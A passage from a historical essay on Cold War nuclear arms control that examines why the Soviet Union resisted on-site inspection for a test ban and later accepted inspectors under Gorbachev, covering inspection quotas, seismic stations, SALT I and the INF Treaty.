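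The reply fails against people who don't want the treaty at all. A weapons designer who thinks his country needs to keep testing will not change his mind when inspectors get better access. Coe and Vaynman answer that even someone who believes in nuclear superiority should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible. That may be true of a state, which pays for the arms race, but a laboratory or an air force receives the money.

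Some of Coe and Vaynman's own evidence also favours Gallagher. They report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe on its own territory, because it was confident that Moscow would refuse and leave it with the "moral high ground." A government that does this is using the demand for inspection to avoid an agreement or to win an argument. Even their account of the 1987 missile treaty, in which Soviet politicians overrule their generals, describes a state that did not act as a single player.

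*Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) describes how such tactics can outlast the people who use them. It criticises arms control experts for assuming that the only proposals that can win enough support in the United States are ones other states can't accept. It argues that experts who accept this assumption help the opponents of arms control, who want it to spread.

The trade-off is still the better starting point for explaining the Soviet side. Khrushchev had no senate to persuade, and the CIA's own papers show that his worry about what inspectors might learn had a basis. Gallagher's account explains more about the American side, because Washington's minimum number of visits was never purely technical. The administration cut its demand too far in two years for seismology alone to explain the change.

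### Weapons that resemble civilian technology

A high *s* can result from how open or closed a state is. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) look for another source in the technology itself. Nearly every technology has both civilian and military uses, and they argue that two features of this overlap determine how hard a technology is to control.

One feature is how easily an observer can tell the military use from the civilian one. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. If the uses look alike, a state needs more monitoring to catch a violation, so the minimum level of detection is harder to reach. The other is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which Vaynman and Volpe call integration. Inspectors who examine a widely used technology will learn about many things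 outside the treaty, which raises *s*.

The worst case is a widely used technology whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" and place drones, cyber weapons and modern space technology in it. Five of the 24 military technologies they examine have ended up there, and the only arms control agreement they find for these five is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. They expect artificial intelligence to be just as difficult.

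Satellites moved into the dead zone over time. In the 1960s American intelligence thought it would be extremely hard for the Soviet Union to hide a bomb in orbit, and the two sides banned orbital bombs without inspection. By the 1980s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and armies and businesses had come to depend on satellites. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that it could not verify a complete ban on anti-satellite weapons, and that the disclosures needed to check compliance might create an unacceptable risk.

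Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, but Vaynman and Volpe regard the technology as isolated. It has few uses besides making electricity and bombs, and it is usually kept at separate, fenced sites. An inspector at a reactor learns almost nothing about tanks or aircraft, and they think this helps explain why so many countries have accepted inspectors under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

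By that reasoning, a nuclear test ban should have been one of the easier treaties to inspect, yet the Soviet Union refused. The difference is probably where the inspectors had to go. Under the 1968 treaty, inspectors visit the nuclear plants that a government declares. Test-ban inspectors would have gone wherever the ground had shaken, past whatever the Soviet Union kept there. Fencing off the technology doesn't protect a country's other secrets when inspectors are looking outside the fence for a possible hidden test.

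## How the difference in secrecy shaped each side's demands

Soviet negotiators tried to limit who could enter their country, where visitors could go and how often they came. American negotiators tried to ensure that a government could not use those limits to keep inspectors away from a secret test. Each side's demands made the other's problem worse, because an escort who could keep inspectors away from a missile base could also keep them away from a test shaft.

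The two sides also started with very different amounts of information about each other. Krass's *The politics of verification* lists the budget documents, congressional hearings and trade journals from which Soviet intelligence could learn about American weapons. To keep a test secret, the United States would have had to hide it from Congress and the press as well as from Soviet seismographs, so Moscow could manage without many inspectors in Nevada. Washington needed inspectors more because it could not expect the Soviet press to report a secret Soviet test.

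### Who would control the inspectors

When the talks began, Soviet delegates wanted a veto over the control commission's decisions to send a team. Time reported that they also wanted a veto over who was on the team and where it went. These vetoes would have protected Moscow against both intelligence officers posing as inspectors and honest seismologists whose route passed an airfield, but they would also have let Moscow stop any inspection that was about to find a test.

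Moscow agreed to give up the veto in return for a cap on visits. Clemens and Griffiths (1965), in *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament*, a study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, date the change to 27 April 1959. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, had suggested fixing the yearly number of visits in advance. The Soviet delegate said his government would not insist on a veto if the two sides agreed on a number. A small quota gave Moscow much of the same protection, because although it could no longer refuse a particular visit, it would know the maximum number it had to accept.

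The Soviet demand for host-country staff at the control posts came from the same fear of espionage, since a Soviet technician would have no reason to listen to Soviet military radio for the Americans. In 1958, the Western experts had refused to let a suspect state keep its own records. By August 1962, however, the United States had agreed that each host country's nationals could run the posts under international supervision.

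This did not satisfy Valerian Zorin, who spoke for the Soviet Union two months later. The United Nations' *First Committee, 1246th Meeting* (1962) records his reply when Western delegates asked why Moscow would not accept posts that they would accept themselves. He said the posts were unnecessary and that anyone so eager to get into Soviet territory must have another motive. He cited a newspaper report that General Taylor, the new chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted more exact knowledge of Soviet bombing targets, and said the posts and inspections could supply NATO with that information. The report was decent evidence that American generals wanted the information, but Zorin did not explain how a seismic station run by Soviet citizens would provide any.

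Moscow had meanwhile brought the veto back in another form. On 21 March 1961 it withdrew its agreement to a single administrator for the control organisation and asked for three, each with a veto. Khrushchev told the American journalist Walter Lippmann that "there are no neutral men." This was mainly a complaint about foreign authority, because an administrator would not search for tunnels himself, though he would choose the people who did.

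Inspection by invitation, which Moscow favoured from the spring of 1962, would have given it more protection than a quota. Moscow could have admitted inspectors to an empty mountainside but refused to let them search beside a missile base. Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, objected that this gave the suspected state a veto. India's delegate, Lall, whose government had helped write the eight-nation memorandum behind the idea, thought the memorandum would still deter violations. An international commission would decide whether an event was suspicious and needed a visit. If the host did not cooperate, the other parties would be free to act as they saw fit.

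Lall had a point, since a host that refused an inspection would risk losing the treaty. But a host might refuse only to protect a missile base, and the treaty would then collapse even though the suspected test was an earthquake. According to Clemens and Griffiths, Washington read the memorandum as making an invitation virtually obligatory, while Moscow read it as leaving the invitation almost entirely voluntary.

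The United States insisted on compulsory access because it had no other way to be sure of reaching a suspicious site. In April 1962 it and Britain called inspection inside the Soviet Union "a point of cardinal importance" in a joint statement that appears in HistoryCentral's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1962). Stevenson concluded from the moratorium that Moscow had ended the previous September that an open society could not make an unverifiable arrangement with a closed one where national security was at stake.

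Within that requirement, Washington was willing to negotiate how inspectors travelled to a site. In his letter of December 1962, Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precaution against spying on the way, provided that inspectors could confirm they had reached the right place and could search it freely. He rejected Khrushchev's suggestion to limit visits to earthquake regions, which would have kept foreigners out of the Soviet heartland. Kennedy considered an unexplained tremor most suspicious in a place without earthquakes. He conceded that such a tremor might happen near a secret defence installation and called this "a real problem," but did not say how to solve it.

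Moscow also demanded intrusive inspection when it feared American cheating. The Americans wanted to set off nuclear explosions for seismic research, and the Soviet delegation insisted on examining the devices to make sure they were not new weapons. In April 1961 the United States offered to ask Congress for permission to let Soviet inspectors look inside the devices.

### Twenty visits or three

Once both sides had accepted a quota, they had to agree on its size. On 26 July 1960 Tsarapkin proposed three visits a year for the Soviet side, saying that more would be unnecessary and would jeopardise Soviet security. Moscow was therefore already objecting on security grounds while it still accepted inspection.

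According to Burr and Montford, the American figure of twenty came from the idea of visiting a fifth of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory, which implies about a hundred such events a year. If inspectors chose twenty of them at random, a single secret test would have a one in five chance of attracting a visit, and the inspectors would still have to find the shaft. If a government carried out five secret tests in a year, inspectors would have about a two in three chance of visiting at least one of the sites. With three visits instead of twenty, the chance would be about one in seven.

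These chances depend as much on the number of unidentified events as on the number of visits. If better instruments reduced the hundred events to fifteen, three visits would again cover a fifth of them. This helps explain why Washington could lower its demand. In August 1962 Kennedy announced that new seismic research would allow fewer inspections, and his administration came to regard eight to ten a year as enough to deter cheating. It later asked for seven. Krass reports that a growing number of American experts thought even the three inspections the Soviets offered would have been enough.

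*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* contains a Western message to Khrushchev, which said the gap between seven and three inspections showed "the effects of two different lines of reasoning." The Americans wanted enough visits to make a cheat fear being caught. Khrushchev thought inspection had no technical purpose, so he saw every visit as a concession.

Papers Past reports that in April 1963 the Western ambassadors in Moscow offered a total number of inspections over several years in place of a yearly quota. The total was believed to be 30 over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. A multi-year total could deter secret tests better than a yearly quota of the same average size, because a government planning a test for December could not count on the inspectors having used up their visits.

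American politics also kept up the number of inspections the United States demanded. Conservative Republicans in the Senate, where a treaty needed a two-thirds majority, wanted an ironclad system. Some Americans also wanted inspection for reasons other than detecting tests. Early in 1959 Eisenhower saw it as a way to open Soviet society to "qualified observers." This was itself a threat to the Soviet government, which depended on keeping its society closed.

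### Stations without people

Automatic stations, called "black boxes," were sealed sets of seismic instruments that could make records inside a country without any foreigners living there. Khrushchev (1962), in *Khrushchev to Kennedy*, a letter of 28 September, welcomed the idea as "mechanical control without men." He offered to accept two or three stations on the territory of each nuclear power, in the areas with the most earthquakes, and others near the borders.

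Khrushchev credited the idea of unmanned stations to two British scientists at a Pugwash conference, where scientists from both blocs discussed arms control. Kennedy had heard that it was a Soviet proposal, and Krass also says the Soviet Union suggested it first. But an official American panel had recommended such stations in March 1959. It estimated that stations 170 kilometres apart, in and around the world's seismic areas, would identify about 98 per cent of the events within the network, down to the equivalent of one kiloton.

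At that spacing, two or three stations would not have covered even Kamchatka, which is about 1,200 kilometres long. Kennedy replied in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev* that his scientists wanted many more stations, and that the records would still leave some events in doubt. In December he complained that the three sites Khrushchev had since named were all outside the areas of highest seismicity. He wanted several stations near Kamchatka and several near Tashkent, though he thought stations in Japan, Pakistan and Afghanistan might reduce the number on Soviet soil. In January Khrushchev agreed to move two of his three sites.

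Kennedy also wanted American or international observers to visit the unmanned stations from time to time with portable seismometers. These visits would have exposed much less than a search for a tunnel somewhere within 200 square kilometres, because the observers would have gone to a known location and Soviet officials could have prepared the route in advance. The Western message of 1963 called the remaining difference over the stations "fairly narrow," while the gap over on-site inspections was still "real and substantial."

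### Whether outside instruments were enough

Khrushchev accepted the stations as a favour to the Americans, because he maintained that instruments outside a country could already monitor a ban. This fourth premise of the Soviet objection predated the reversal of November 1961. Clemens and Griffiths show that the Soviet government was already denying the need for inspectors in late 1955 and did not accept them for a test ban until June 1957. The claim was reasonable when Moscow first made it, because nobody had yet carried out a fully contained underground explosion, but it was much harder to defend for underground tests.

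Zorin tried to defend the Soviet position on detection in October 1962 by pointing out that seismographs thousands of miles away had registered Gnome, the American explosion in New Mexico, and that sixty-five countries had detected a French test in the Sahara. Khrushchev had told Thompson much the same in July. These examples show that distant instruments could detect an explosion, but not that they could identify one. In the distant records, Gnome appeared so deep that it would have passed for an earthquake.

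In January 1959, new American data raised the Geneva experts' estimate of unidentified earthquakes from at most 100 a year worldwide to 1,500. By April, the prospect of better equipment had brought it down to 300. A Soviet official could reasonably have suspected that Washington picked the number it needed. Burr and Montford say that the American warning in January turned out to be mistaken.

The fourth premise was therefore closer to the truth than most American officials believed. But Stevenson said the Soviet Union had repeatedly declined invitations to show what its instruments could do. A government deciding in 1962 whether to stop testing could not rely on evidence that nobody had produced.

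### Control in step with disarmament, and inspection by zones

Moscow also demanded that control keep pace with disarmament. Khrushchev feared that the United States would collect information about Soviet forces and then keep its own weapons. At his meeting with Kennedy in Vienna on 3 and 4 June 1961, the Soviet side suggested that test-ban inspection without general disarmament would amount to espionage. On 12 June the Soviet delegation in Geneva told the Western powers to accept the Soviet terms or merge the test-ban talks into talks on general disarmament.

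Moscow had earlier offered to admit foreign officers at a conference on surprise attack in November 1958. It proposed 28 control posts in the Warsaw Pact countries, six of them in the Soviet Union, and 54 on the Western side. The posts would have stood at railway junctions, major ports and main roads, with three or four officers from each side at every post. An officer at a railway junction would have seen far more of the Soviet army than a seismologist in the Pamirs. In return, Moscow wanted fewer foreign troops in Europe and no nuclear weapons in either part of Germany. It seems to have been prepared to accept some spying if the military gain was large enough, and a test ban offered it no comparable gain in Germany.

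The United States designed inspection by zones to answer this demand. Each country would be divided into zones and would open a share of them equal to the share of weapons it had given up. A country that had cut its weapons by 30 per cent would open 30 per cent of its zones. Inspectors would see only part of the country at first, but a government that hid weapons in any zone would risk having that zone opened next.

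Khrushchev objected to Thompson in July 1962 that the plan protected only a country whose forces were spread out. According to the Office of the Historian, he argued that the Soviet Union had few missile bases and that the Americans knew where they were, so they could easily arrange to inspect them all. Suppose a country has ten zones and keeps all its missiles in three of them. If the two sides draw three zones by lot, the chance of drawing exactly those three is one in 120. If the inspecting side chooses the zones and already knows where the missiles are, it can see every missile after a 30 per cent cut.

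Choosing zones by lot would have answered part of this, but the Soviets had so few bases that even one unlucky draw could have exposed a large share of the force. Khrushchev also thought the Americans wanted to take away the weapon that could reach them while keeping their overseas bases for use against him, and no method of choosing zones could meet that objection.

### Whether spying was the real reason

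Stevenson said he could not understand why Moscow had accepted some inspection a year earlier but would not now. Many people in the West thought espionage was an excuse. Moscow might have wanted to hide tests or keep testing. It might have been making propaganda, or Khrushchev might have been giving way to his generals. The table compares these explanations with what Moscow did.

| Possible real reason | Accepted inspection in principle, 1958–61 | Withdrew acceptance, 1961 | Offered two or three visits, December 1962 | Accepted inspectors in Antarctica, 1959 |
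|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of spying | Fits if visits are few | Does not explain the date | Fits | Fits |
| Hiding tests | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits only if three visits were too few to matter | No bearing |
| Wish to go on testing | Fits while Moscow was not testing | Fits well | Fits, because a test series was ending | No bearing |
| Propaganda | Fits | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits |
| Pressure from the military | Fits if Khrushchev could resist it | Fits | Fits if he had regained some freedom | No bearing |

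A government that planned to cheat would have wanted a ban on all tests with no inspectors, because it could keep testing after its rival stopped. Moscow proposed almost exactly such a ban in November 1961. In September 1962 Khrushchev offered a five-year halt to underground tests, again without inspectors. He also turned down Western offers of a treaty that would have let both sides test underground openly.

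Moscow had little experience with underground testing, the kind it would have needed to hide. In April 1961 Khrushchev told Lippmann that the Soviet Union had never tested underground because in a war it would use the biggest weapons. The remark was self-serving, but it fit the huge atmospheric explosions that followed that autumn. No secret Soviet test from the moratorium has come to light. When Moscow wanted to test again, it announced the decision and tested in the atmosphere.

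The Soviet wish to go on testing explains the timing much better. The Soviet position began to harden in March 1961, and Moscow resumed testing on 1 September with a series that Stevenson said had long been in preparation. A government preparing such tests had no use for a treaty that spring and needed a reason not to sign one. Khrushchev followed the same pattern in 1962. In July he told Thompson that another series would begin in early August, and implied that a ban might be possible once it was over. He renewed his offer of inspections in December.

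This explanation also accounts for Moscow's dislike of the limited treaty. Zorin said that the United States had carried out more than fifty underground tests and wanted to restrict the Soviet Union while it continued its own testing. The Soviet Union had far less experience with underground tests, so he was probably right that the United States would gain at first. But the wish to test does not explain why Khrushchev still refused to allow more than three visits after the 1962 test series, or why he preferred black boxes to people.

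Propaganda influenced how Moscow presented its proposals. Clemens and Griffiths found that Moscow often announced changes of position in speeches and open letters before its negotiators mentioned them. In his memoir in Time, Shevchenko recalls asking Gromyko how to explain a step that Moscow had recently said would put it at a disadvantage. Gromyko answered that no explanation was necessary, because the decision would have a "tremendous political effect." Shevchenko also describes the 1959 disarmament plan as a propaganda success that Western leaders recognised as a ploy.

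Refusing inspectors was poor propaganda, since it let the Americans ask what Moscow was hiding. Khrushchev also cited espionage in private. In 1963 he told the British ambassador that the British and American scientists who favoured inspection worked for governments "seeking to introduce spies into USSR." In his memoirs, when he was no longer negotiating, he wrote that inspectors would have discovered "we were in a relatively weak position."

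The military had reasons to push Khrushchev. Shevchenko describes the anger after Khrushchev decided to cut 1.2 million men from the armed forces, and repeats a navy captain's account of officers weeping as workers cut up nearly finished ships for scrap. Burr and Montford say that the military pressed Khrushchev to end the moratorium. This is evidence that officers wanted more weapons and tests, but not that they forced him to withdraw inspection. If they did, they very likely argued that inspectors would expose Soviet forces, and military pressure would then have been one way the fear of spying affected policy.

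The Antarctic Treaty suggests that Soviet leaders did not object to inspection on principle. On 1 December 1959 the Soviet Union, the United States and ten other countries agreed to use Antarctica only for peaceful purposes. They banned military bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests and nuclear explosions there, and allowed on-site inspection. Coe and Vaynman argue that Moscow could accept this because the inspections would take place outside Soviet territory and so would not endanger its other military secrets. They conclude that ideology or unfamiliarity with inspection cannot explain its refusals elsewhere.

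That conclusion seems right, but the Antarctic Treaty does less to show that Moscow feared spying. Inspectors at a polar station would neither see Soviet missiles nor exercise authority inside the Soviet Union, so a government that cared only about sovereignty would have signed too. In December 1959 Moscow also accepted inspection for a test ban in principle, and the contrast between Antarctica and Soviet soil appeared only later.

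Whenever the Soviet Union allowed inspection at all, it insisted that foreigners be few and their visits predictable, and the fear of spying best explains this. The decision to resume testing, not the fear of spying, explains why Moscow withdrew its acceptance in 1961. Khrushchev could hold both motives at once. If he was really worried about inspectors, espionage would have been an easy argument to use when he had another reason to avoid a treaty.

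### Proposals the Americans expected Moscow to refuse

The Americans also found it useful to make a demand they expected Moscow to reject. Krass cites a count in which 20 of 22 American arms control proposals included some intrusive monitoring, compared with 6 of 9 Soviet ones. But he warns that these totals are weak evidence of what either government would have accepted, because both made proposals they knew the other would turn down, a practice one historian called "onus-shifting."

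The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, wrote that Nixon told his delegation to demand on-site inspection if Moscow proposed banning MIRVs, missiles that carry several warheads and can aim each at a different target. Smith thought the president must have known that Moscow was very unlikely to accept inspection.

Coe and Vaynman describe an earlier case from 1964, when the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles and bombers at existing levels and checking the freeze by inspection. A senior American official later said that inspecting each other's inventories was no more acceptable to the Americans than to the Russians. Officials worried that inspectors might learn about American warheads and the devices that helped them get past missile defences. Washington could avoid mentioning this worry in public because it expected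 Moscow to refuse first.

The American demand for test-ban inspections was probably more sincere. If the United States had only wanted a refusal, it would have had no reason to cut its figure from twenty visits to seven, consider accepting five, or bargain over the position of a black box near Tashkent. Still, Eisenhower had seen the issue's propaganda value as early as 1954, when he said that accepting a moratorium could put the Russians "on the spot." Khrushchev was also largely right when he told Thompson that the Pentagon did not want a test ban. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs wrote that the United States could achieve or keep superiority in all areas of nuclear weapons technology "only through an energetic test program in all environments."

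### Agreements about what could be seen from outside

Because the 1963 treaty left out underground tests, the two sides did not have to settle whether three inspections were enough. Stevenson had estimated the previous autumn that such a treaty would solve nine-tenths of the problem. He based this on where most tests took place at the time, but both sides could move their testing underground.

Something similar happened with missiles in 1972, when the first round of SALT produced two accords, known together as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles, and an interim agreement limited the launchers of long-range missiles. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Technology and politics* notes that the ABM Treaty was the first to use the phrase "national technical means of verification." Both accords relied on such means, and neither provided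 for inspectors. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's means or deliberately hide weapons from them.

The failed freeze of 1964 would have covered much the same weapons as SALT I. Coe and Vaynman think SALT I succeeded because satellites had made inspectors unnecessary. They point out that the negotiators also switched from limiting missiles to limiting silos and submarines, because American satellites could reliably detect launchers but not the missiles themselves.

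Satellites can explain only part of why the Soviet Union rejected a freeze on launchers in 1964 but accepted a limit in 1972, because the United States was already photographing Soviet launchers from space in 1964. Satellite cameras improved between those years, but the balance of forces also changed. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union far behind in numbers. By 1972 it had caught up, so a limit on launchers would no longer keep it behind.

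Moscow also had to tolerate reconnaissance satellites. It first condemned them as a violation of international law, then dropped the objection in 1963 without explanation. SIPRI suggests that Soviet leaders had realised how useful their own satellites would be. American satellites remained a major source of targets for nuclear war planners, the same danger Moscow had seen in Open Skies. But inspectors could talk to villagers and look inside sheds, which was impossible by satellite, and inspections would have given foreign officials some authority on Soviet soil.

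Kokeyev and Androsov, two Soviet officials, see the same preference in other agreements of the period. They write that governments accepted verification when nobody was likely to use it soon, as with the right to visit stations on the Moon under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Governments also accepted it when it did not directly affect the nuclear powers, as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or when each side could rely on its own instruments.

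This way of reaching agreement left out anything the instruments could not detect. Satellites could count silos but not the warheads inside a missile's nose cone, and SALT I put no limit on MIRVs.

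## How the Soviet Union came to accept inspectors

Between 1986 and 1988 the Soviet Union let foreign inspectors and scientists onto its territory while it was still a largely closed state, so a closed society is not enough to make a government refuse inspectors. The General Staff announced plans to declassify broad information about the strength and equipment of the armed forces only in September 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Plans to Ease Armed Forces Secrecy* (1988). *Glasnost and Secrecy in the Soviet Military* (Tsypkin, 1990) cites a general who still wanted to keep some eighteenth-century maps secret, and a 1989 handbook that told officer cadets on leave not to speak with strangers.

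### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. That August he halted Soviet nuclear tests and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined it, but the Reagan administration declined. In September Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist close to Gorbachev, told his American colleague Frank von Hippel that Moscow might let an outside group set up seismic instruments on Soviet soil.

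Von Hippel recalls in *Arms Control Physics* that the idea nearly failed. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, asked both leaders to let private scientists run the stations. The Soviet foreign ministry found this unacceptable, and Cochran was ready to give up when a colleague suggested trying the Soviet Academy of Sciences instead. The Academy agreed in May 1986. Less than two months later, American seismologists were recording in Kazakhstan, 100 kilometres from the Soviet test site.

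Their three stations were small, temporary versions of the control posts that Moscow had rejected in 1961. They exposed little at first, because the Soviet Union did not test again until February 1987. Moscow also stood to gain from them, because a Soviet explosion looked larger from abroad than an American one of the same size. The hot rock under Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the rock under Kazakhstan does. When analysts applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska, where the rock also carries waves well, they got 300 kilotons.

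Throughout the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" breaking a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. In their 1993 article *The politics of verification*, Gregory van der Vink and Christopher Paine trace the accusation to American analysts who had corrected for only about half the difference between the US and Soviet test sites. Foreign instruments at a test site could help a country that was complying with the treaty disprove such accusations.

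The United States was less eager for such stations. In 1979 it had proposed one at Obninsk, in Russia, and the Soviet Union had accepted. The US government then decided that the export controls it had imposed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ruled out sending the equipment. In 1987 the White House rejected a congressional plan for twelve stations in the Soviet Union, although it also complained that seismologists had no hard data from there. American and Soviet scientists went ahead with a joint programme anyway in April 1988, and eventually planned about 20 stations, roughly as many as the Geneva experts had wanted on Soviet soil thirty years earlier.

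### Manoeuvres, missiles and a measured explosion

Since January 1984, 35 states had been negotiating in Stockholm over ways to make a surprise attack in Europe less likely, such as advance notice of large military exercises. At the end of August 1986, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, told the conference that his country would accept inspection on its territory. The Los Angeles Times' *Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm Talks* called this the real breakthrough. In September the states agreed that a government that suspected an unannounced exercise could demand an inspection, which the host could not refuse.

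The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported that this was the first time Moscow had accepted automatic inspection of its conventional forces deep inside the country. But no state had to accept more than three inspections a year, which was also Khrushchev's highest offer, and hosts could keep inspectors out of restricted areas and defence installations. Moscow wanted the inspectors to use planes that the host provided and flew. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported that NATO diplomats feared a host might supply defective planes. The final text left the choice of aircraft to the two states concerned.

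The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, went much further. It banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to the National Security Archive (2019), the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. In the first year, American inspectors watched the destruction of 945 Soviet missiles, and Soviet inspectors watched the destruction of 324 American ones. For the first three years, each side could also make twenty short-notice visits a year to sites on an agreed list. The United States had also asked for twenty inspections a year in 1961, but at places that nobody could list in advance.

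In 1988 each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The Reagan administration wanted to check the 150-kiloton limit with a method called CORRTEX, in which engineers lower an electrical cable into a second hole about ten metres from the bomb's. The shock wave from the explosion crushes the cable from the bottom up, and physicists estimate the yield from how fast the cable shortens. Several dozen Soviet scientists watched a demonstration in Nevada in August, and the Americans took their equipment to Kazakhstan in September. This work brought the Americans much closer to Soviet weapons secrets than seismologists in the Pamirs would have been.

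The cables in Nevada indicated a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. Soviet seismographs far from the site indicated 140, which the Soviet news agency TASS said was the planned yield. This gave some support to the old Soviet claim that distant instruments were enough, but only for a large explosion that everyone knew about. CORRTEX couldn't have caught a secret test either, because it required drilling near the bomb, and a country testing in secret would not invite foreigners to do that. Moscow then agreed to let the Americans publish the yields of its own shot and five earlier tests. According to van der Vink and Paine, the US government refused to release them.

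### Why Moscow changed its mind

The simplest explanation is that the Soviet Union was no longer weak. Shearer, an American air force colonel, notes in *On-Site Inspection for Arms Control* (1985) that the superpowers already had rough parity when they began their strategic arms talks in 1969. Each could absorb a first strike and still do unacceptable damage to the other. If this explains the change, the objection of 1962 was reasonable for a country with few missiles and became less so as the arsenal grew. Parity made inspection safer for the Soviet Union, but it gave Soviet leaders no reason to want inspectors, and they had parity for more than fifteen years before they admitted any.

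Gorbachev wanted inspection, or at least the agreements that required it. Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, finds that the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, already favoured arms talks when he took over, and that the General Staff was a leading force behind them. Inspection was much more contentious. Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, credits the Soviet decision at Stockholm to accept inspection to Gorbachev, his new foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze and the diplomat who led the negotiations there. Together they overcame opposition from the military and the KGB. Hotta also argues that the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986 was not decisive.

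Macmillan's former chief scientific adviser, writing in The New York Review of Books in 1989, likewise called Soviet acceptance of inspection under the INF Treaty a political decision made at the highest level. He thought officials could have argued about verification forever. If he was right, Khrushchev may have had more freedom in 1962 than his negotiators suggested. But Gorbachev had thousands of warheads to rely on if he overruled his generals. His circle also worried less about an attack. Shevardnadze publicly warned against worrying too much that someone would use force against the Soviet Union.

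The INF Treaty also offered Moscow a large military gain by removing American missiles in Europe that could reach Soviet targets within minutes. The National Security Archive reports that the Soviet military supported the treaty for this reason, although many officers disliked also giving up the shorter-range missiles. Moscow had been ready to make a similar trade over Germany in 1958, but a test ban never offered Khrushchev a comparable gain.

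Von Hippel thinks the scientists' project in Kazakhstan probably had a bigger political effect than Gorbachev's halt to testing, because it showed that Moscow would accept monitoring inside the Soviet Union before the INF Treaty required it. He took part in the project and may overrate it. The foreign ministry had turned the same idea down, but the scientists succeeded because Velikhov had access to Gorbachev. American seismologists worked near the Soviet test site and did no evident harm, which makes the alarm about control posts in 1962 seem exaggerated. The comparison is imperfect because the project's three temporary stations needed far fewer people than the 19 permanent posts in the Western plan.

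Coe and Vaynman, drawing on memoirs and Politburo accounts, stress another reason. Soviet political leaders concluded that the military was resisting inspection mostly to hide bureaucratic excess and incompetence, and that visits might embarrass the officers but would hardly change the balance of power. According to Tsypkin, secrecy hid, among other things, favouritism in promotions and the gap in living standards between the high command and other officers. In 1988 Vladimir Rubanov, a researcher at a KGB institute, attacked the Soviet "cult of secrecy" in the Communist Party's main journal. He wrote that the lack of information about Soviet forces helped opponents of disarmament to speed up the arms race. Thompson had made a similar point to Khrushchev in 1962.

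Some of what the army concealed in 1962 was surely incompetence too, and would have been no use to an attacker. But incompetence mattered more then, because a badly run missile base in 1961 might have been one of the few that could hit back at the United States. By 1987 the country had hundreds of others, and a badly run base was an embarrassment.

Americans who suspected that Moscow was hiding more than its weakness were sometimes right. For years Soviet officials denied that a large radar near Krasnoyarsk violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, until Shevardnadze admitted it in October 1989.

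Parity and Gorbachev's politics together explain most of the change. Parity greatly reduced what an attacker could gain from inspection, and Gorbachev was the first leader to act on this. Many officers never accepted his view. In May 1989 the Defence Ministry's newspaper printed an article called "Perestroika, Glasnost... Espionage," which listed INF verification among the ways American intelligence was gathering information.

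### Washington retreats from its own proposal

As Moscow began to accept inspection, the United States was realizing that it had asked for too much. Its negotiators had called for inspections "anytime, anywhere," with almost unrestricted access to any site connected with missiles. Coe and Vaynman place this proposal in the first round of INF talks, between 1980 and 1983, while the National Security Archive dates it to March 1987. The demand seems to have continued after the first round, because Time reported that in the summer of 1987 American negotiators were still asking for "challenge" inspections of factories and missile sites on 24 hours' notice.

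*An Assessment of the Utility of On-Site Inspection for INF Treaty Verification*, a study by Baker, Hart and Doherty for the US Defense Nuclear Agency from about 1983, concluded that inspection had to be fairly intrusive to be most useful. It also warned that the United States and its allies might not accept such inspection themselves, whatever the Soviet position, a possibility that went untested as long as Moscow refused.

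Moscow then stopped refusing inspections. On 14 April 1987 Gorbachev offered George Shultz, the American secretary of state, verification measures that went beyond what Washington was prepared to accept. In August Shevardnadze proposed very strict inspection of missile sites, factories and chemical weapons installations. The FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies resisted the American demand for inspections because they feared the Soviets might agree to it. A Pentagon official told Time that the thought of Soviet inspectors in a Martin Marietta missile plant "drove our people up the wall." At the end of August the American negotiators in Geneva asked for challenge inspections at only a few facilities.

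The White House explained that strict inspections were less necessary now that both sides would destroy all their missiles of this class. The argument had some merit, because a single missile anywhere would prove a violation of a total ban. Under an earlier plan, each side would have kept 100 missiles, and inspectors would have had to check that neither had more. But this does not explain why the FBI and CIA objected. Coe and Vaynman report that American officials worried about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes, and that the CIA recommended having no inspections at all.

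Shearer had suggested a few years earlier that the United States could admit Soviet inspectors without asking for the same right in return because, he argued, Moscow could already follow American forces from open sources. This is persuasive for the number of missiles, but open sources do not describe how engineers shape a stealth aircraft or machine a guidance system. The CIA had wanted to keep inspectors away from such details as early as 1951.

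An open state has fewer places to protect than a closed one, but it can guard them just as closely. The United States may even have had more to lose than the Soviet Union from inspections of missile plants, because its plants belonged to private companies with trade secrets and legal rights against searches, whereas a Soviet minister could order a plant director to admit inspectors.

### A sensor at the factory gate

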